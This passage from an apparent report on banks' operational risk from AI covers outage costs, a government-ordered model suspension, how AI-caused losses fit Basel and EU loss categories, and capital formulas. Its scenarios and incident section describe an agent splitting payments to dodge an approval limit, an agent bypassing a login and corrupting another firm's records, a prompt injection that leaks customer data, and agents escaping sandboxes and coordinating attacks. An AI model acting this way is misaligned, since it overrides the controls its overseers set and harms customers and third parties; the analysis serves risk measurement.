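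Five days after the update, the insurance firm Parametrix estimated the direct loss to the Fortune 500, the largest US companies, at $5.4bn excluding Microsoft. *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) attributes $1.149bn of this to banking and estimates that about three-quarters of the health and banking companies had direct costs. Parametrix, which sells insurance against such outages, based its estimate on its own monitoring data rather than on losses that banks had reported. The figure may also include lost income, which a bank would not record as an operational loss. There is no public total for the losses banks recorded, so the $1.149bn is best treated as a rough upper guide for the US banks in the group.

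The Amazon Web Services (AWS) outage of October 2025 is closer to the example bank's situation, because nine of the bank's ten services run on one cloud. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, two copies of an automated program updated the same internet address record at nearly the same moment, which left the record empty. Other systems could then no longer find DynamoDB, a database that many AWS services depend on. Engineers restored the record in under three hours, but by then other parts of the cloud had built up backlogs, and the whole event lasted about 14 and a half hours.

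In Britain the disruption lasted from 7.48 in the morning until after ten at night. Retail Banker International listed Lloyds, Halifax and Bank of Scotland among the affected banks and reported that ANZ customers in Australia had intermittent problems for much of the day. A London Stock Exchange Group data feed also failed, according to MPA's *Lloyds, Halifax, HMRC all hit by massive Amazon problem*. None of these reports gives a figure for any bank's losses, and no public figure seems to exist.

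The part of AWS's account most relevant to banks planning to hand whole services to AI concerns Amazon Connect, a call-centre system that companies rent. Callers heard busy tones, error messages or silence, and some call-centre staff could not sign in. The staff were at work and knew how to help, but they needed the failed system to take over.

Insurance covers little of this. The analytics firm CyberCube estimated insured losses from the AWS outage at $38m to $581m and noted that most policies start paying only after 8 to 12 hours, according to Risk & Insurance's *AWS Outage Loss Estimates Range from $38M to $581M*. If a policy pays only for the hours after the wait, it would cover 2.5 to 6.5 hours of a 14.5-hour outage and none of a five-hour outage, the average for the British banks. Policies also often cap payments for a supplier's failure below their main limit, according to the Actuarial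 Review. Parametrix expected insurance to cover at most 10% to 20% of the loss from the CrowdStrike outage. A bank estimating its own cost should probably assume that it will pay nearly all of it.

### Models that disappear

An outage ends when engineers fix the fault, but a withdrawal may have no end date.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government ordered it to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and it thought the risk was minor.

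Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including American customers whom the order did not target. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) records that the government lifted the controls on 30 June and access returned on 1 July. Customers had almost no warning and lost access for more than 18 days.

No bank has published a loss from the withdrawal, and any losses were probably small. Fable 5 had been on general sale for only three days, which is hardly enough time for a bank to approve a model, let alone build a service on it, and Anthropic's other models kept working. An order covering all of them would have been more serious for a bank like the example bank, which has six services on one provider.

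Anthropic added safeguards to Fable 5 when it restored the model, and requests that trigger the security controls now go to an older model, Opus 4.8, according to *Anthropic is restoring Fable 5, but questions linger* (Crosman, 2026). A bank that had tested Fable 5 in its first three days would therefore have had reason to test it again.

*Anthropic curbs and cost fears spur banks to shop around for AI*, from the trade publication Risk.net, describes non-US banks responding to the episode by spreading their work over more providers, for fear that access could end abruptly. Adding a second American provider may not be enough, because a government order can reach rival companies at once, even if they share no data centre. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that in the same period Washington asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

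A bank can also lose access to a model because of its contract. In April 2026 it emerged that Goldman Sachs had removed Claude from its bankers in Hong Kong. Goldman had consulted Anthropic and adopted a strict reading of its contract, under which staff there should not use any Anthropic product, according to Zawya's *Goldman Sachs bars Hong Kong bankers from using Anthropic AI, source says*. The bank's internal platform carried other models, such as Gemini and ChatGPT, so the cost was probably close to nothing, though no figure exists. Goldman probably would not have recorded any cost as an operational loss either, because no process or system failed. The case is a reason for banks to note which countries each contract covers when they map their dependencies.

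### Why AI outages have cost banks so little

In June 2025 a routine server update at OpenAI disrupted ChatGPT for much of a day. In November 2025 a fault at Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, cut users off from ChatGPT and Claude for several hours. No bank has published a loss from either outage.

The simplest explanation is that most AI in banks still helps employees do their jobs. When a drafting tool stops working, the employee writes the letter without it. The work takes longer, but the bank was already paying the employee, so it has no loss to record. Such an outage can waste thousands of hours and add almost nothing to the loss data used in the capital rules.

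Poor records may also partly explain the lack of published losses. A Wolters Kluwer study found that 72% of banks had no "kill switch" for their AI models and no failure reporting (Crosman, 2026, *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*). A bank that does not report AI failures cannot add up what they cost. The lack of published losses is therefore weak evidence that losses are low, though low losses are plausible given how banks use AI today.

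Outages begin to cause cash losses once the AI runs the service. A bank that has moved its customer chat to an AI agent will eventually employ fewer people to answer chats. When the agent stops, too few staff remain to take over, so the bank has to hire people or leave customers waiting, and it loses money either way.

An outage can also stop an AI agent partway through a task. An agent that repairs failed payments might send a corrected payment and lose its connection before recording that it did so. If it then starts again from the beginning, the bank pays twice. An employee who loses a drafting tool still knows which letters have gone out, but an agent may have no record of what it has done unless its designers made it keep one. Sandle (2026), in *When banking AI meets cloud failure*, argues that keeping a model accurate is no longer enough, and that the harder engineering problem is keeping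 AI systems under control when the infrastructure around them breaks.

### An estimate for the example bank

The example bank's figures are illustrative. Suppose first that provider A is down for one working day and that its models only assist staff. A thousand employees each lose an hour. The bank makes up half the lost time with overtime at €60 an hour, so the loss is 500 × €60, or €30,000.

Now suppose the models run the six services and provider A permanently withdraws the models. The bank hires temporary staff at €1,500 a week each to do the work by hand until it can move each service to another model. The waiting times come from the bank's map, with two months counted as nine weeks and six months as 26.

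| Service on provider A | Temporary staff | Weeks | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer chat | 200 | 9 | €2.70m |
| Phone call notes | 50 | 2 | €0.15m |
| Mortgage document checks | 60 | 26 | €2.34m |
| Repair of failed payments | 80 | 9 | €1.08m |
| Fraud alert summaries | 40 | 2 | €0.12m |
| Money-laundering case reports | 50 | 9 | €0.68m |
| Total | 480 | | €7.07m |

The temporary staff cannot start at once. If 5,000 failed payments a day go unhandled for two days, and one customer in five receives €100 for the delay, compensation adds €0.2m. This brings the total to about €7.3m, more than 200 times the cost of the one-day outage. If provider A came back after three weeks, roughly as Anthropic's models did, the total would be about €2.2m.

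The time needed to replace a model has a large effect on the estimated loss. Checking mortgage documents takes 60 people and chat takes 200, but the two cost nearly the same because the mortgage service takes 26 weeks to move to another model. Cutting that to nine weeks would save the bank about €1.5m.

How much of the €7.3m appears in the bank's loss records depends on how the bank covers the work. Payments to a staffing agency should count because they are an outside expense caused by the event. If the bank instead reassigned 480 of its own employees, it would record almost none of the cost, though their usual work would suffer.

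The loss could be much larger if the bank handles the replacement badly. TSB's redress and fines came to about £16 per customer. If the example bank had four million customers, the same cost per customer would total more than €70m. A withdrawal makes such a failure more likely because it pressures the bank to switch systems quickly and skip tests, which is what caused TSB's failure.

The weakest part of the estimate is how often these events happen. For ordinary outages, the failure rate of the British banks' own systems is a guide. If provider A failed at that rate, eight times a year, one-day outages would cost €240,000 a year with AI assisting staff. The only evidence on withdrawals is one government suspension, which lasted less than three weeks. A permanent withdrawal would cost an average of €0.73m a year if it happened once in ten years, or about €0.15m if it happened once in 50, and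 there is too little evidence so far to tell which frequency is more accurate.

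## Classifying losses caused by model behaviour

A model can cause a bank losses while it is working normally, as well as when an outage or withdrawal stops it. Before the bank can record such a loss, someone has to decide which category it belongs to. Deloitte's report *CTRL + Operational Risk* lists several "AI native" risks that, in the firm's view, do not map directly to the industry's usual top-level categories. They include hallucination, which is fluent but false output, and prompt injection, in which an attacker feeds a model text that makes it depart from its instructions. One way to test this claim is to try classifying some losses under Basel's list of loss types.

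The type assigned to a loss has no direct effect on capital, because Basel's formula uses a bank's total losses across all types. But managers and supervisors look for patterns by type, and the classification rules also determine whether some losses enter the operational loss data.

### Basel's seven event types

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sorts operational losses into seven event types and gives examples of each. Several of the examples could describe an AI failure:

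| Event type | What it covers | Entries that could fit an AI failure |
|---|---|---|
| Internal fraud | Acts intended to defraud, steal or get round the law or company policy, involving someone inside the bank | "Transaction type unauthorised" |
| External fraud | Acts intended to defraud, steal or get round the law, by an outsider | "Hacking damage", "Theft of information" |
| Employment practices and workplace safety | Breaches of employment and safety law, injury claims, discrimination | "All discrimination types" |
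| Clients, products and business practices | Unintentional or negligent failures towards clients, and flaws in products | "Model errors", "Breach of privacy" |
| Damage to physical assets | Natural disasters, terrorism, vandalism | None |
| Business disruption and system failures | Interrupted business and broken systems | "Software" |
| Execution, delivery and process management | Failed processing, and relations with trade counterparties and vendors | "Model / system misoperation", "Outsourcing", "Vendor disputes" |

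The Committee has not updated this list since Basel II, long before generative AI. But two of its entries mention models and two mention suppliers.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation supplementing Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026) keeps the seven types and divides them into 26 categories. It entered into force on 23 September, according to A&O Shearman's *Final technical standards on operational risk calculation and reporting under CRR3* (2026). A bank must give each loss event one type and one category, choosing the most relevant if several fit. It then adds every applicable flag from a list of 15, such as "Third-Party risk".

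AI appears by name in one of the 26 categories, "Model methodology". This category covers errors in a model itself, and under its description an error due to an AI component could count as model risk.

The details and figures in the six cases that follow are illustrative.

### A chatbot misadvises thousands of customers

The example bank's chat assistant tells 5,000 customers that they can repay their mortgages early without a charge. They repay, the bank charges them, and they complain. The bank pays each of them €60 in compensation, or €300,000 in all.

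The event type "Clients, products and business practices" fits this case well. It covers unintentional failures to meet an obligation to specific clients, so no intent to harm is required. Its entries include "Retail customer disclosure violations", which closely describes the case, and "Model errors".

The loss could also be classed under "Outsourcing", which belongs to a different event type, because a vendor supplied the assistant. The European Banking Authority (EBA) dealt with this overlap when it drafted the EU categories in its *Draft regulatory technical standards on establishing a risk taxonomy on operational risk* (2025). It turned Basel's vendor entries into a flag, so the bank files the loss as bad advice and separately marks that a third party was involved.

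The size of the losses causes more difficulty than their classification. Each €60 payment is far below the €20,000 minimum for a loss to count under Basel rules. The Basel Committee tells banks to group all losses with a common root cause into one event, so the €300,000 total counts. But if a bank's complaints staff handled the 5,000 cases separately and didn't notice the common cause, the bank would record none of these losses.

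Whether a refund counts as a loss also depends on timing. Suppose the assistant led customers to overpay and the bank refunded them. The Basel Committee does not treat the refund as a loss if it falls in the same accounting period as the overpayment, but a refund in a later period can count. If a bank closes its accounts in December, an error that staff find in November may not appear in the loss data, though it may appear in full if they find it in January.

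### An unannounced update worsens lending decisions

Provider A updates its model without telling its customers. After the update, the example bank's mortgage document checks sometimes treat a household's gross income as its take-home pay, so the bank approves loans that the borrowers cannot afford. Some borrowers default, and the bank loses €2m.

"Model errors", "Model / system misoperation" and "Outsourcing" would all describe the event. But the €2m probably never enters the operational loss data, because the Basel Committee excludes losses related to credit risk if the bank's risk-weighted assets for credit risk already account for them. This avoids counting the same loss twice, and it normally applies to bad loans. The €2m therefore still affects required capital, but as ordinary bad lending, and the operational loss data would not show that a model had changed.

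The EU has a flag for credit-related losses that banks leave out of their credit risk figures. One respondent argued in *Response to consultation on Regulatory Technical Standards on operational risk loss* that banks could never use this flag, because every credit fraud leads to a default and defaults already count under credit risk. The same reasoning would apply to loans that a faulty model approved.

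Some costs would remain in the operational data, such as legal fees or compensation for borrowers who should never have received the loan. If the update had instead made the model too strict, the bank would have turned away good customers. It would have lost only future interest, which is not an operational loss, and no loss data would include the families refused a mortgage.

The EU categories also rest on the assumption that a bank builds its own models. One covers errors in the model and another covers wrong implementation or use. The EBA kept them apart because different parts of a bank generally handle design and implementation. When a bank buys a model, the provider designs it and can change the design long after the bank has implemented it.

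### An agent makes payments nobody authorised

The agent that repairs failed payments may send at most €10,000 at a time without approval. It splits a €40,000 payment into four and sends all four parts to an old account number. By the end of the day it has done this ten times and misdirected €400,000.

A bank would more plausibly file a loss caused by model behaviour under "Model / system misoperation", in execution, delivery and process management, than under "Transaction type unauthorised". The second label seems to fit, but it belongs to internal fraud, which requires at least one "internal party" and an act of a kind intended to defraud, steal or get round rules. A program is not a party in any ordinary sense, and the employees who installed it did not intend any of those things.

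If a clerk split payments to stay under the limit, the bank would have reason to suspect fraud and investigate a bypassed control, but when an AI agent does it, the loss is classified with processing mistakes. The corresponding EU category explicitly includes losses from typing errors ("fat finger" losses).

The EBA's first draft separated accidental from intentional breaches of sanctions and money-laundering rules. The EBA dropped the distinction after banks replied that they would rarely know which was which when they recorded an event. An AI agent's intent would be even harder to establish, so a bank would do better to record what happened and which control failed.

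If a criminal had tricked the agent into paying, external fraud would fit without strain, because a person would have intended the theft.

Suppose the example bank recovers all €400,000 within three days. Under the EU regulation, banks leave out losses that they fully recover within five working days. The bank's loss data would therefore contain no sign that its agent can get round a payment limit, even though the bank had discovered this.

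### An agent damages another firm's systems

An AI agent collecting documents for a company loan cannot open a file on the website of the borrower's law firm. It bypasses the login, corrupting the firm's records. The law firm demands €500,000 from the bank.

Basel's closest category for this loss is probably "Miscellaneous non-client counterparty disputes", though that stretches the meaning of "counterparty". The closest EU category covers breaches of law that have no category of their own. It falls under clients, products and business practices, which is a different event type from Basel's closest match. Basel's "Hacking damage" does not fit because it is part of external fraud, which covers acts by outsiders, and the damage here comes from the bank. "Vendor disputes" does not fit because the law firm works for the borrower, not the bank, and "Damage to physical assets" does not fit because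 records on a server are not physical.

The payment would count as an operational loss under any of these labels, because Basel's definition includes legal risk, but only once the bank sets money aside for a probable claim. If the law firm blames its own software and never contacts the bank, the bank has no loss to classify. If provider B, whose model runs the agent, pays the firm directly, the bank probably has no loss either, because the Basel Committee's guidance on outsourced activities does not treat costs that the supplier bears as the bank's operational losses.

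### A manipulated model leaks customer data

The example bank's letter-sorting software, which runs on provider A without the bank's knowledge, receives a letter containing a hidden instruction. The model follows the instruction and adds other customers' account details to the reply. Criminals use the details to take money from 300 accounts, and the bank refunds the customers.

Two event types are plausible: external fraud, which includes "Theft of information", and clients, products and business practices, which includes "Breach of privacy". The choice depends on whether the bank sees itself as the victim of a theft or as the party that failed to protect its customers, and both can be true.

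"Hacking damage" fits less well because the attacker only sent a letter and didn't break into anything. The EU category for data theft covers data stolen from "bank systems by any means", which is broad enough to include this trick. But if the data leaked from provider A's servers, a literal reader could object that these are not bank systems, and the bank might have to use the privacy category instead.

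Basel's guidance is clearer on how to count the loss. In a nearly identical example, a breach of confidential information is followed by fraud against many customers, and banks record the refunds and extra costs, such as reissuing cards, as a single event.

### A model error causes trading losses

A model that summarises company announcements for the example bank's traders misplaces a decimal point in a profit figure. The traders buy the shares, discover the mistake and sell at a loss of €2m.

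The boundary rule for trading losses is the opposite of the one for loans. The Basel Committee treats operational losses related to market risk as operational, so the whole €2m goes into the operational loss data. If provider A's update had caused both the bad mortgages and the bad trade, the bank would have lost €4m, and half of that would appear in the data.

Basel's table lists "Model errors" as a kind of product flaw within the event type for clients, which is an odd fit for a bank trading for itself, since it has no client. "Model / system misoperation" is the more natural choice under Basel, but the EU puts "Model methodology", its category for errors in the model itself, under the client type. One respondent, in another *Response to consultation on Regulatory Technical Standards on operational risk loss*, objected that this puts errors in a part of the taxonomy that has always been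 for conduct. The EBA left the category where it was. Under the final rules, every loss in that event type automatically gets the flag "Legal risk – Misconduct", so the bank would have to record a misplaced decimal point in a model as misconduct.

Classifying the loss also requires distinguishing an error from a bad forecast. If the model had read the announcement correctly but wrongly predicted that the shares would rise, most people would call the loss an unlucky investment. A model's investment recommendation can combine a misread fact with a poor judgement, and staff would then have to decide how much of the loss came from each.

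### Did the losses find a category?

All six losses can be classified, although the damage to the law firm fits only if the wording is read loosely. The claim that model behaviour has no risk category is therefore wrong as it stands. Deloitte's examples mostly describe causes. A hallucination costs a bank nothing until someone relies on it, and the result is then bad advice, a wrong payment or an inaccurate report, all of which Basel's list covers. Deloitte also observes that most banks are fitting AI into their existing categories instead of creating a new one.

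The claim has more force when a supervisor wants to find these losses again. The EU has a flag for model risk, but the European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026) fixes where banks may use it. They must use it for the two model categories, may use it for data management losses and may not use it anywhere else. Applied to the six cases, a reasonable choice of categories gives this result:

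| Loss | EU category | Model-risk flag |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's bad advice | Improper distribution and marketing | Not allowed |
| Lending errors (costs other than bad loans) | Model methodology | Required |
| Unauthorised payments | Processing and execution failures | Not allowed |
| Damage to another firm | Breaches of statute and regulations | Not allowed |
| Leaked customer data | Data theft and manipulation | Not allowed |
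| Trading loss | Model methodology | Required |

A supervisor who searched for the flag would find two of the six. Another bank might file the chatbot's advice under "Model methodology", raising the count to three. The rule calls for the most relevant category, and reasonable people will disagree about whether bad advice from a model is mainly an advice failure or a model error.

### Incidents so far

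AI agents have already acted beyond their instructions, although the best-known cases happened at AI companies. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. The evaluation group METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, August 2026). About 700 of them joined the attack, and their main aim seems to have been to learn how the testers scored them. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026).

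Anthropic has had similar trouble. *Anthropic's model breakout another wake-up call for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports the company's admission that its agents three times left their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, and attacked other companies' systems. These incidents resemble the law firm's case, which fits Basel's list worst. Neither company was acting for a bank, but banks buy models from both.

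The clearest recent incident at banks themselves is the hack in South Korea, in which the attacker probably used AI tools. Any losses are easy to classify as external fraud, because someone outside the banks intended the attack. Basel's event types do not distinguish attacks that use AI from those that do not, so a rise in AI-assisted attacks would appear only as a rise in fraud.

Regulators are treating loss of control as a real possibility. According to Anand and colleagues, US examiners have been asking banks whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems. They also quote a senior executive at a large European bank who is worried about potentially major damage to banking and markets within six months.

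No bank appears to have published a loss that it attributes to its own AI model's behaviour. This is weak evidence that such losses are rare, because a bank could correctly classify one as mis-selling or a processing error. Large banks have to disclose their yearly operational losses, but an outsider would see such a loss only as a slightly higher total.

### What gets lost in the records

Suppose provider A's unannounced update affects four of the example bank's services on the same night. The figures are again illustrative:

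| Effect of the update | Cost to the bank | Operational loss recorded | Event type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat gives wrong advice on repayment charges | €0.3m | €0.3m | Clients, products and business practices |
| Mortgage checks misread incomes | €2.0m | None | Counted under credit risk |
| Payment agent misdirects €0.4m, recovered in three days | None | None | – |
| Money-laundering case reports omit transactions, and the regulator fines the bank | €1.0m | €1.0m | Execution, delivery and process management |
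| Total | €3.3m | €1.3m | |

The operational loss data contain about 40% of the cost, split between two event types, and the bank may be fined years after it pays the compensation. The bank should group the two entries into one event if it knows that they share a root cause. But the provider did not announce the update, and the chat and anti-money-laundering teams may never compare their findings. Even if they do and the bank merges the entries, the event gets only one type, so the statistics will omit either the bad advice or the faulty reports.

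Banks may record the cause only as free text. The Basel Committee requires them to collect descriptive information about the drivers of each loss, with more detail for larger losses. One bank may write "vendor model change" and another "incorrect output from assistant", so a supervisor cannot easily add up losses with the same cause. The EBA considered requiring a standard form for causes but decided that the existing categories and flags give enough detail to identify the main ones. That seems too optimistic when a provider's update causes four different kinds of problem.

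The categories do not identify the provider either. When the EBA consulted on its draft, some respondents called the lack of any reference to third- and fourth-party failures a significant omission, and one suggestion was to add a separate category for disruption at these suppliers. The EBA instead put all system failures into one category. The third-party flag covers subcontractors, so a bank can use it for a model provider it has no contract with, but it shows only that some supplier was involved. A supervisor with flagged losses from ten banks could not tell whether they involved one supplier or ten. The registers of suppliers that EU banks keep under DORA do name them, so adding a register entry number to each loss would close much of this gap at little cost.

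Incident records include some events that loss data omit. DORA requires financial firms to record every ICT-related incident, whether or not it causes a loss, though they must report only major ones to the authorities. The misdirected payments might be recorded, but the chatbot's bad advice probably would not be, because DORA defines an incident by harm to the security of a firm's systems and the advice did not breach security.

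The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial regulators, has a reporting format that covers causes in more detail. *Cause Types*, an annex in an unofficial online copy of the format, lists standard causes and allows more than one per incident. Firms also report how confident they are in the cause, and whether it lay inside the firm, at a direct provider or further down the supply chain. A bank could use this format to describe provider A's update well, if it learned of the update.

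No reporting format can capture harm that nobody notices. If a few hundred more customers had received the same wrong advice and paid the charge without complaining, the loss data would not include them. It would also miss customers who kept a mortgage because the assistant had wrongly told them that the charge was high. Sampling the assistant's conversations would find both groups.

### Flags for climate, cyber and perhaps AI

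The Basel Committee faced a similar problem with climate change, which causes many kinds of loss. Its December 2022 guidance gave examples from three event types: storm damage to buildings, a power cut that interrupts services, and a lawsuit over a misleading claim about a green fund. The Committee did not change the seven event types. It suggested that, where feasible, banks could make losses with a climate-related root cause identifiable in their databases, for example with a flag.

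An AI flag could work the same way. It would keep old and new data comparable, and nobody would have to decide whether a chatbot's mistake is a model error or bad advice.

The EBA's experience with climate flags shows what difficulties an AI flag would face. Banks objected that they could not tell whether climate change had caused a particular hailstorm. The EBA therefore had them flag every loss from extreme weather, whether or not climate change was to blame. Banks could likewise flag every loss involving an AI system and assess the system's contribution later. Respondents also complained that they would have to identify most climate-related losses by hand, event by event. The EBA cut its five proposed environmental, social and governance flags to one, plus another for greenwashing.

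Cyber-attacks are an even closer precedent. The EBA first proposed a separate category for them, then replaced it with a flag because cyber losses could fall under several event types.

The final EU list has no AI flag. WatersTechnology's *New EBA taxonomy could help integrate emerging op risks* cites experts who expect the extra flags to help banks track risks such as AI. Banks would have to combine flags to do this. Losses related to outside technology providers must have both the ICT and third-party flags, so a bank could search for losses with those two flags and the model-risk flag. Because of the restrictions on the model-risk flag, the search would miss the chatbot, the payments, the leak and the law firm. Dropping the model-risk flag from the search would return every cloud outage and faulty software update.

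A plain "AI involved" flag would also become less useful over time. If AI systems take part in most of a bank's processes, they will take part in most of its losses, and the flag will do little to distinguish one loss from another. It would be more useful if banks also recorded who made the model, which version was running, and whether it advised an employee or acted by itself. The bank may not know the version, as the unannounced update shows, but even a blank field would be informative. The history would be short in any case. EU banks must sort losses by event type back to 2016, but they need not apply the finer categories and flags to losses before 2025.

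### What ORX's categories add

ORX, an industry association that collects operational loss data from its members, went further than the regulators in 2019 by publishing its own list of event types, after many firms had moved away from Basel's. The list has separate categories for conduct, cyber and third-party risk, so a bank using it does not have to record a supplier's failure under "Outsourcing".

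ORX's *Cause and Impact Operational Risk Reference Taxonomy* (2020) made the more important addition a year later. It has firms describe causes and impacts separately from the event. ORX calls this a "bow tie", with causes leading into the event on one side and impacts leading out on the other. For the example bank's chatbot, the cause would be a change at a supplier, the event bad advice to customers, and the impact €300,000 of compensation. The bad mortgages would have a different event and impact but the same cause, so a search by cause would find both.

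ORX also has an AI flag. According to Deloitte, the flag applies to events, causes and impacts, so a bank can mark any incident that involves AI, whatever its main event type. Deloitte's example is a machine-learning system that misclassifies transactions in regulatory reports, leading to a fine and reputational damage. Deloitte calls the flag a useful workaround but not a substitute for better governance.

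ORX has been bringing its categories into the loss data that members share, so that banks can compare their losses. ORX's *Banking Operational Risk Reporting Standards* now include its event types, causes and flags. The shared data could become the best collection of AI-related bank losses, but that depends on members recognising when AI played a part in a loss.

EU supervisors will receive less detail about AI losses than ORX does. ORX's *EBA finalises new operational risk event taxonomy* (2025) explains that a bank using ORX's event types in full can derive most of the EU categories from them, and ORX has given its members a conversion table. The EU list has no equivalent of ORX's AI flag, so a bank that flags its AI losses for ORX will drop the flag when it prepares the same losses for its supervisor.

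The flag also records that AI was involved, but not which company made it. If an update from provider A caused losses at ten ORX members, the pooled data might show a cluster of AI losses across several event types within a few months. Someone would still have to ask the banks to learn that they had all used the same model.

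## Calculating the operational risk capital requirement

Basel's formula for operational risk capital uses a bank's size, taken from its accounts, and its total operational losses over the past ten years, regardless of event type. Some jurisdictions, including the EU, exclude past losses from the calculation. The formula does not account for suppliers, so a bank's reliance on a few model providers affects the requirement only after it has caused a loss. In the EU, even such a loss hardly changes the requirement.

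### The formula, step by step

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets the requirement as a product of two numbers:

operational risk capital requirement = BI component × Internal Loss Multiplier

The first number comes from the Business Indicator (BI), the measure of a bank's size. The BI is the sum of three parts, and each part uses an average of the past three years:

- **Interest, leases and dividends:** the interest the bank earns minus the interest it pays, up to a cap of 2.25% of its interest-earning assets, plus its dividend income.
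- **Services:** fees received or fees paid, whichever is larger, plus other operating income or other operating expenses, whichever is larger.
- **Financial:** the net result on the trading book (what the bank holds in order to trade) plus the net result on the banking book (everything else). A loss counts as a positive number, because the BI measures how much business a bank does, however badly it goes.

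The BI component is 12% of the first €1bn of the BI, plus 15% of the part between €1bn and €30bn, plus 18% of anything above that.

The Internal Loss Multiplier (ILM) adjusts the BI component for the bank's own record. The bank takes its average annual operational losses over ten years and multiplies them by 15 to get the loss component. Then:

ILM = ln(e − 1 + (loss component / BI component)^0.8)

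Here ln is the natural logarithm and e is about 2.718. If the two components are equal, the ratio is 1 and the ILM is ln(e), which is also 1. A bank with no losses would have an ILM of ln(e − 1), or about 0.54, so the ILM can reduce the requirement by at most 46%. The ILM has no upper limit, but the logarithm makes it rise slowly. A bank whose loss component is three times its BI component has an ILM of only 1.42.

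Banks with a BI of €1bn or less normally have an ILM of 1 whatever they lose.

### The example bank's requirement

The figures below are illustrative, like all those for the example bank, and are three-year averages.

| Item | In the accounts | Counts towards the BI |
|---|---|---|
| Net interest income | €6.0bn, below the cap of €6.75bn (2.25% of €300bn) | €6.0bn |
| Dividends | €0.1bn | €0.1bn |
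| Fees | €2.6bn received, €0.9bn paid | €2.6bn |
| Other operating items | €0.5bn income, €0.3bn expenses | €0.5bn |
| Trading book | €0.6bn profit | €0.6bn |
| Banking book | €0.2bn loss | €0.2bn |
| BI | | €10.0bn |

The BI component is 12% of €1bn plus 15% of the remaining €9bn, which is €0.12bn + €1.35bn = €1.47bn. The bank's operational losses have averaged €98m a year, so its loss component is 15 × €98m, also €1.47bn. The ILM is therefore 1 and the requirement is €1.47bn.

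Multiplying the capital requirement by 12.5 gives €18.4bn of risk-weighted assets for operational risk. Suppose the bank has €150bn of risk-weighted assets in total and €24bn of capital. Its capital ratio is 16%, and operational risk accounts for about an eighth of those risk-weighted assets.

### What one large loss does

Suppose a failure at provider A costs the bank €500m in a single year, an extreme case at about seven times what a failure on the scale of TSB's would cost this bank. The ten-year average loss rises by €50m to €148m, and the loss component rises to €2.22bn. The ratio of the loss component to the business indicator component is then 1.51, which gives an ILM of about 1.134. The capital requirement rises by €197m, from €1.47bn to about €1.67bn.

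This calculation holds the BI constant, which is realistic for the example bank in the short run. The loss raises the three-year average of other operating expenses from €0.3bn to €0.47bn, but the BI stays the same because other operating income is still larger, at €0.5bn. If expenses had already been the larger item, the loss would have added €167m to the BI and €25m to the BI component for three years.

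Paying the €500m cuts the bank's capital to €23.5bn and its capital ratio to 15.7%, ignoring tax and that year's profits. The higher ILM then adds about €2.5bn of risk-weighted assets, which lowers the ratio to 15.4%.

| Loss caused by provider A | New average annual loss | ILM | Rise in the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| €7.3m (withdrawal, handled well) | €98.7m | 1.002 | €3m |
| €70m (failure on TSB's scale) | €105m | 1.021 | €30m |
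| €500m | €148m | 1.134 | €197m |

For a bank with an ILM near 1, each extra euro of loss raises the requirement by about 40 to 44 cents.

The requirement rises only after the loss event and stays higher until the loss drops out of the ten-year window. A bank could become steadily more dependent on provider A for nine years with no change in its requirement. If it then suffered a loss and fixed the problem completely, it would still have the higher requirement for another decade.

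Having to hold €197m of capital is also a weak incentive to keep a backup, because the bank only has to fund that amount with shareholders' money instead of borrowing. If shareholders expect a return seven percentage points above the interest on the bank's debt, this costs about €14m a year, which is small next to the €500m the bank has already lost. Fear of the loss itself should be a much stronger incentive.

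The multiplier could also raise capital requirements at a bad time. If ten such banks each lost €500m to the same failure, their combined requirements would rise by almost €2bn soon after they had lost a total of €5bn of capital. Some might respond by lending less.

### Which losses count

National supervisors may raise the €20,000 minimum for a loss event to €100,000 for banks with a BI above €1bn. The minimum applies to the event's total loss over the ten-year window, not to each payment. If a faulty AI system costs a bank €16,000 in one year and €7,000 in the next, the event meets the €20,000 minimum because the total is €23,000.

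Banks deduct recoveries, including insurance payouts, from their losses only once they receive the money. Suppose provider A agrees to pay the example bank €200m towards its €500m loss. The bank counts the full €500m until provider A pays. After that, the net loss is €300m, the ILM falls to 1.084 and the increase in the requirement shrinks from €197m to €123m. A dispute with a provider therefore keeps the requirement higher for as long as it delays payment.

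The bank's initial loss also depends on who pays first. If provider A itself compensated the bank's customers for €200m of the damage, the bank would start with a loss of €300m, because costs that a supplier bears are not the bank's losses.

Losses enter the data on the date the bank accounts for them. For a legal claim, this is when the bank sets money aside, and any extra cost of a later settlement counts in the year of the settlement. In a case like TSB's, the compensation would enter and leave the window in different years from the fines. A bank that buys another bank also adds that bank's losses from before the purchase to its own data.

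Once the example bank had left provider A, it could ask its supervisor to disregard the €500m. The rules allow banks to exclude losses that are no longer relevant, with supervisory approval, but such exclusions should be rare. The supervisor may require a loss to stay in the data for a minimum period, for example three years, before it can be excluded, and will consider whether the same cause could arise elsewhere in the bank. If the bank had moved its six services from provider A to provider B, it would have a hard time arguing that the same cause could not arise elsewhere.

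If a supervisor finds that a bank's records fail the data standards, the bank must hold at least the full BI component, and the supervisor may impose an ILM above 1. But a bank whose records look sound would have a slightly lower requirement than a more careful bank if it never recognised that 5,000 complaints had one cause.

### What the formula leaves out

A second bank with the same accounts and loss history as the example bank would also have to hold €1.47bn, even if it had spread its ten AI services over five model providers and two clouds and tested a backup for each service. The example bank has six services on provider A, nine on one cloud and no backups.

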